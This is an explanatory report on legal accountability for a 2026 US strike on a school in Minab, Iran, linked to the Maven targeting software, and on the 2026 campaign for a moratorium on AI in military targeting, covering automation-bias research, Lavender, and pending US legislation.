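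Commanders bear the most responsibility. American military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it is negligent rather than willful. A commander can also be criminally responsible for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. But after American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, Central Command disciplined about 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. It held that the errors were unintentional and therefore did not amount to a war crime.

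The UN mission applied a lower threshold to Minab. It found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. It also found that this "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, which is recklessness. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Most accounts identify the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, but EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which arguably better describes two precise hits on one building.

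If the mission is right about the facts and the law, Minab does not show the gap Crootof describes, because somebody acted recklessly and existing law covers recklessness. But the law is open to dispute. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. If intent is necessary, the resulting gap has little to do with AI, since it also existed at Kunduz.

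Establishing the facts is a bigger difficulty. The mission attributed awareness of the risk to "the US", but a court can convict only a person. Prosecutors would need to know who received the warnings CNN described, whether those warnings mentioned Minab or only old records in general, and who decided to go ahead.

Maven could matter a great deal here, because a commander who honestly believed that the software had screened out stale records would have been less aware of the risk, and so might have been negligent rather than reckless. Overreliance on AI would then be a defence. This seems a better argument for the critics than Sparrow's, because decision-support software could lower the culpability of everyone involved even while people formally make every decision. The defence would be weak for anyone who had received a specific warning, and a commander would still have to explain why the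 belief was reasonable.

The United States has the clearest legal responsibility. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and owes compensation for violations, whether or not anyone can identify the guilty individual. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation to the victims. The mission cannot compel payment, and it cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court, and American law bars most suits against the government over combat or over injuries abroad. The State Department said it gives the mission's findings no credibility, and the White House said only Iran had committed war crimes in the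 conflict.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. Torpey reports that some personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, and the Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately. In March President Trump blamed Iran. That month more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon has not publicly answered. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN, but by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A source told CNN this was because the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that in October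 senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections. Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the strike.

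## The 2026 call for a moratorium, and the line between decision support and autonomous weapons

In June 2026, with the Minab inquiry still unpublished, two groups of campaigners asked governments to stop using AI to choose targets. Diplomats and the older campaign had concentrated on autonomous weapons. They began to look beyond these weapons in 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and reports from Gaza and Ukraine then drew their attention to decision-support systems.

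### What the campaigners demand

Human Rights Watch made its case in a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Together with Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 300 member organisations, it wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also wants states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force and how this affects civilians. The moratorium would last until states had met four conditions:

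- Systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data or on data that someone gathered in violation of human rights.
- People keep meaningful human control over every system, which must work at a speed and scale that its users can mentally cope with.
- A person always deliberates, with adequate information, before using force.
- Systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

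None of these conditions is numerical, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum review time, so governments and campaigners could argue indefinitely about whether a state had met them. The phrase "as the basis for" is also open to dispute. The Pentagon could say that its commanders already base their decisions on intelligence and only use Maven to organise it. On a broader reading, the moratorium would stop Maven from recommending targets at all.

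The digital rights organisation Access Now wrote the second appeal, *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, with Amnesty International. They published it on 15 June and updated it on 23 June, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026). News reports such as JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* referred to more than 200 groups and advocates, but the final list has 137 organisations and 165 individuals. Dozens of the individuals gave Google or Google DeepMind as their employer. Stop Killer Robots signed, but Human Rights Watch is not on the list.

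The signatories go further than Human Rights Watch, asking states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and setting no conditions for resuming it. They ask companies to stop selling or servicing decision-support systems for kill chains, and to refuse contracts with forces that may be violating international law. They also ask companies to withhold AI for non-lethal military decisions until real accountability and human control are possible. They reject the idea that a "human in the loop" or guardrails inside a model can currently solve the problem.

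### Three arguments for stopping

Human Rights Watch argues first that militaries are using AI faster than anyone can test it. Engineers can check some software by formal proof, but this is hard to do with probabilistic systems, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. Trying a system out on real people is no substitute for testing. Under the law of war, attackers are expected to foresee the effects of their methods well enough to limit them, which they cannot do if they don't know how a system will behave.

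This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons. With Maven, the military knows what a Tomahawk missile will do to a building but may not know whether the building is a lawful target. Commanders have a duty to verify that, and they can fulfil it even with a poorly tested tool by checking the result independently. For Maven, the argument therefore depends on how much checking people actually do.

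The second argument is about speed. The law requires "feasible" precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. A soldier under fire can do less than a planner with a month. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but argues that a military should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If commanders adopt software that produces targets faster than their staff can verify them, they caused the shortage of time themselves, and they could slow down or hire more reviewers.

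That reasoning is persuasive for planned attacks on buildings, where the attacker picks the day. It is less persuasive for defense against an incoming missile, because the enemy determines the timing. A harder case lies between the two, when a commander argues that a fast opening assault protects friendly troops by destroying launchers before the enemy can use them. That is a legitimate military consideration under the law, but it could justify haste only for the targets that pose such a threat, not for the rest of the list.

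The third argument is that AI can weaken the judgment it is supposed to support. Users may defer to the output, and they often cannot see what data went into it or how reliable it is. The decision-maker then applies the law to a picture of the situation that they have, in Human Rights Watch's words, "no means of testing".

### When approval becomes a formality

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a SIPRI publication by Blanchard and Bruun (2025), divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase. Militaries already use decision support to find and rank targets in the second phase, and can use it in the third and fourth. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas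 the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only when a person believes it and acts on it.

That person is a real safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the user into "a passive approver". An officer can also reject a bad recommendation, but will have trouble noticing when the software has left out a relevant fact or ranked a better target too low to appear on the screen.

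The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest looking at when and how people interact with a system in use, not only at its category.

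Critics' usual example of approval without real review is Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Human Rights Watch, citing +972 Magazine, reports that Lavender produced tens of thousands of names and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each before a strike. They reportedly often checked only that the target was male, though they knew some of the names were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 10,000 names in about 56 hours, while spending an hour on each would take five officers a full working year.

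Israel disputes this picture. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes army procedures that confine such systems to early intelligence gathering, followed by corroboration and review by legal advisers. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also says that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. This would shift the blame from the reviewers to the commanders, but the names Lavender produced would be no more accurate.

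Lavender is an imperfect guide to Maven. It rated individual people using inferences from data about them, and a reviewer would need to know a good deal about a man's life to spot a mistake. Maven's best-documented work concerns vehicles, equipment and buildings, and anyone with a current map could have found the error at Minab. Maven also covers far more of the kill chain. The 20-second figure describes one army's practice and doesn't show how long American reviewers take. In both systems a person formally approves the target, so that approval alone is poor evidence of control.

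### What experiments show about automation bias

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how people respond to an AI's advice on a simple military task. Participants had to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures with some features hidden, and had ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

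Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more once they know a little about it, and to become more careful as they learn more.

But changing an answer is not necessarily bias, because people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, barely better than tossing a coin.

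The newer study, by Kahn and colleagues, tested people closer to the military personnel who would use these systems. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original survey. Cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, against 23% for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as thoroughly tested, while the description hardly affected the civilians. On the easier pictures, civilians switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9% of trials. The AI was wrong in only about half the trials, so they followed its wrong advice nearly a fifth of the time.

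Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians, and suggest that military training may help, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for civilians, so they had less reason to abandon their first answer.

Neither study shows how often Maven's users defer to it. Cadets are not experienced targeting staff, and a test with ten pictures is unlike months of work with a tool that is usually right. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate, so a reliable system may cause more complacency than the experiment could detect. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. Researchers recognise another kind of automation bias, in which people fail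 to act because the machine raised no alarm. The officials' account of Minab, where users expected Maven to flag stale records, fits that kind much better.

### The case for keeping the software

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, defended Maven before a House subcommittee in May 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he recalled analysts watching drone video for sixteen hours a day and said Maven's engineers had built tools that "amplify human judgment". Fatigue is a real problem for analysts working without AI. But his evidence of success was the number of targets struck and a cut in targeting times "from days into seconds". The statement gives no error rate and does not mention civilians.

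Distrusting a machine when it is right can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode that identification. A rule that led soldiers to distrust software in general could make such errors more likely.

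AI might also be used specifically to protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use it to map critical infrastructure and better estimate the harm an attack would cause. Software could also check each proposed target against a no-strike list, a military's register of schools, hospitals and other protected places, though this would help only if the list were up to date. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts such promises with reports from Gaza that decision support can make unlawful harm worse.

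The two appeals would treat these uses differently. Software that can only remove targets from a list is arguably not "the basis" for attacking anyone, so Human Rights Watch could allow it. The Access Now statement would halt it too. That seems a mistake, since a tool that can only veto attacks poses much less danger to civilians than one that proposes them, as long as staff don't treat the lack of a veto as approval to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) objects more broadly that the question should be whether a particular use is acceptable, not whether AI is. Human Rights Watch also says that different uses call for different responses, which is hard to reconcile with a moratorium on "any AI system".

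Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, favours rules for military AI tools over withdrawing them. He told Small Wars Journal that tools like Maven had been strong assets for national defence, but that the military needs guidelines on how to use them and who is accountable for misuse (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). He called human oversight of lethal AI a "legal, moral, ethical imperative", but acknowledged that terms such as meaningful human control are open to interpretation.

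Anthropic let the military use its model Claude, including within Maven, but not in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

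Anthropic's reason was that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, a phrase the Access Now statement quotes. Accepting decision support is consistent with this if people catch the model's mistakes. If they approve its suggestions without checking, an unreliable model is nearly as dangerous as it would be in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's position therefore depends on how well people review the model's suggestions, which a supplier can hardly observe on a classified network.

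Human Rights Watch also reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo, which ordered faster adoption, had "apparently" dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That reading is doubtful, because the requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and in July Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* still described it as existing policy. Its future was uncertain, though, because on 5 June President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI.

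### Narrower rules, and where they stand

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of a human doing a similar job. According to Just Security, the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill keeps the ban but drops the waiver and its error-rate test.

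Congress could still apply such a test to decision support, which would at least add a number to the moratorium's vague conditions. But an error rate alone is not enough, because the number of mistakes also depends on the number of targets. If 2% of targets are wrong, there are two mistakes in 100 targets and twenty in 1,000. Software that lets a military strike ten times as many targets would need one-tenth the error rate to keep the number of mistakes the same.

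In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill on 17 July that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. It would exempt missile defence, according to Axios. The bill comes close to what the critics want and would let the military keep Maven. But it might not have saved the school in Minab. People had listed the site as military before Maven recommended it, so the military could have denied that the target was AI-generated, or "verified" it against the same outdated database. The rule would need to cover every target that passes through the software and require a recent, independent source.

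Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes a mandatory pause after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role. He takes the idea from software engineering, where teams stop releasing new versions once a service has failed too often. The pause would come too late for the first victims, but it would have forced an early public account of Minab. Someone outside the military would have to judge whether the evidence was credible, since Central Command dismissed the survivor's claims after Barisha, apparently without contacting him.

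Of the four approaches, the moratorium would most surely protect civilians from errors that AI introduces, but it would also allow any errors that AI would have prevented. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two. Independent verification combined with a mandatory pause looks like the better option, because both address failures that have already occurred and neither requires a government to abandon a tool it has just made central to its operations.

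Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lawmakers have partly taken up this concern. One House provision would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, which would bring Maven under a policy written for autonomous weapons. The Senate draft would require training in how to question and override AI, and would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility". Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires assessing the civilian harm an AI system might cause, or addresses the pace of AI-assisted campaigns.

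None of this was law by mid-October. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put robust guardrails in the final version. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January.

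A moratorium is further off, because states at the UN are still divided over whether to negotiate a binding treaty even on autonomous weapons. They were due to decide in 2026 whether to continue their current talks, according to Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their joint call in August for bans and restrictions on those weapons. A treaty on those terms would not cover the Maven Smart System as long as a person approves each strike.
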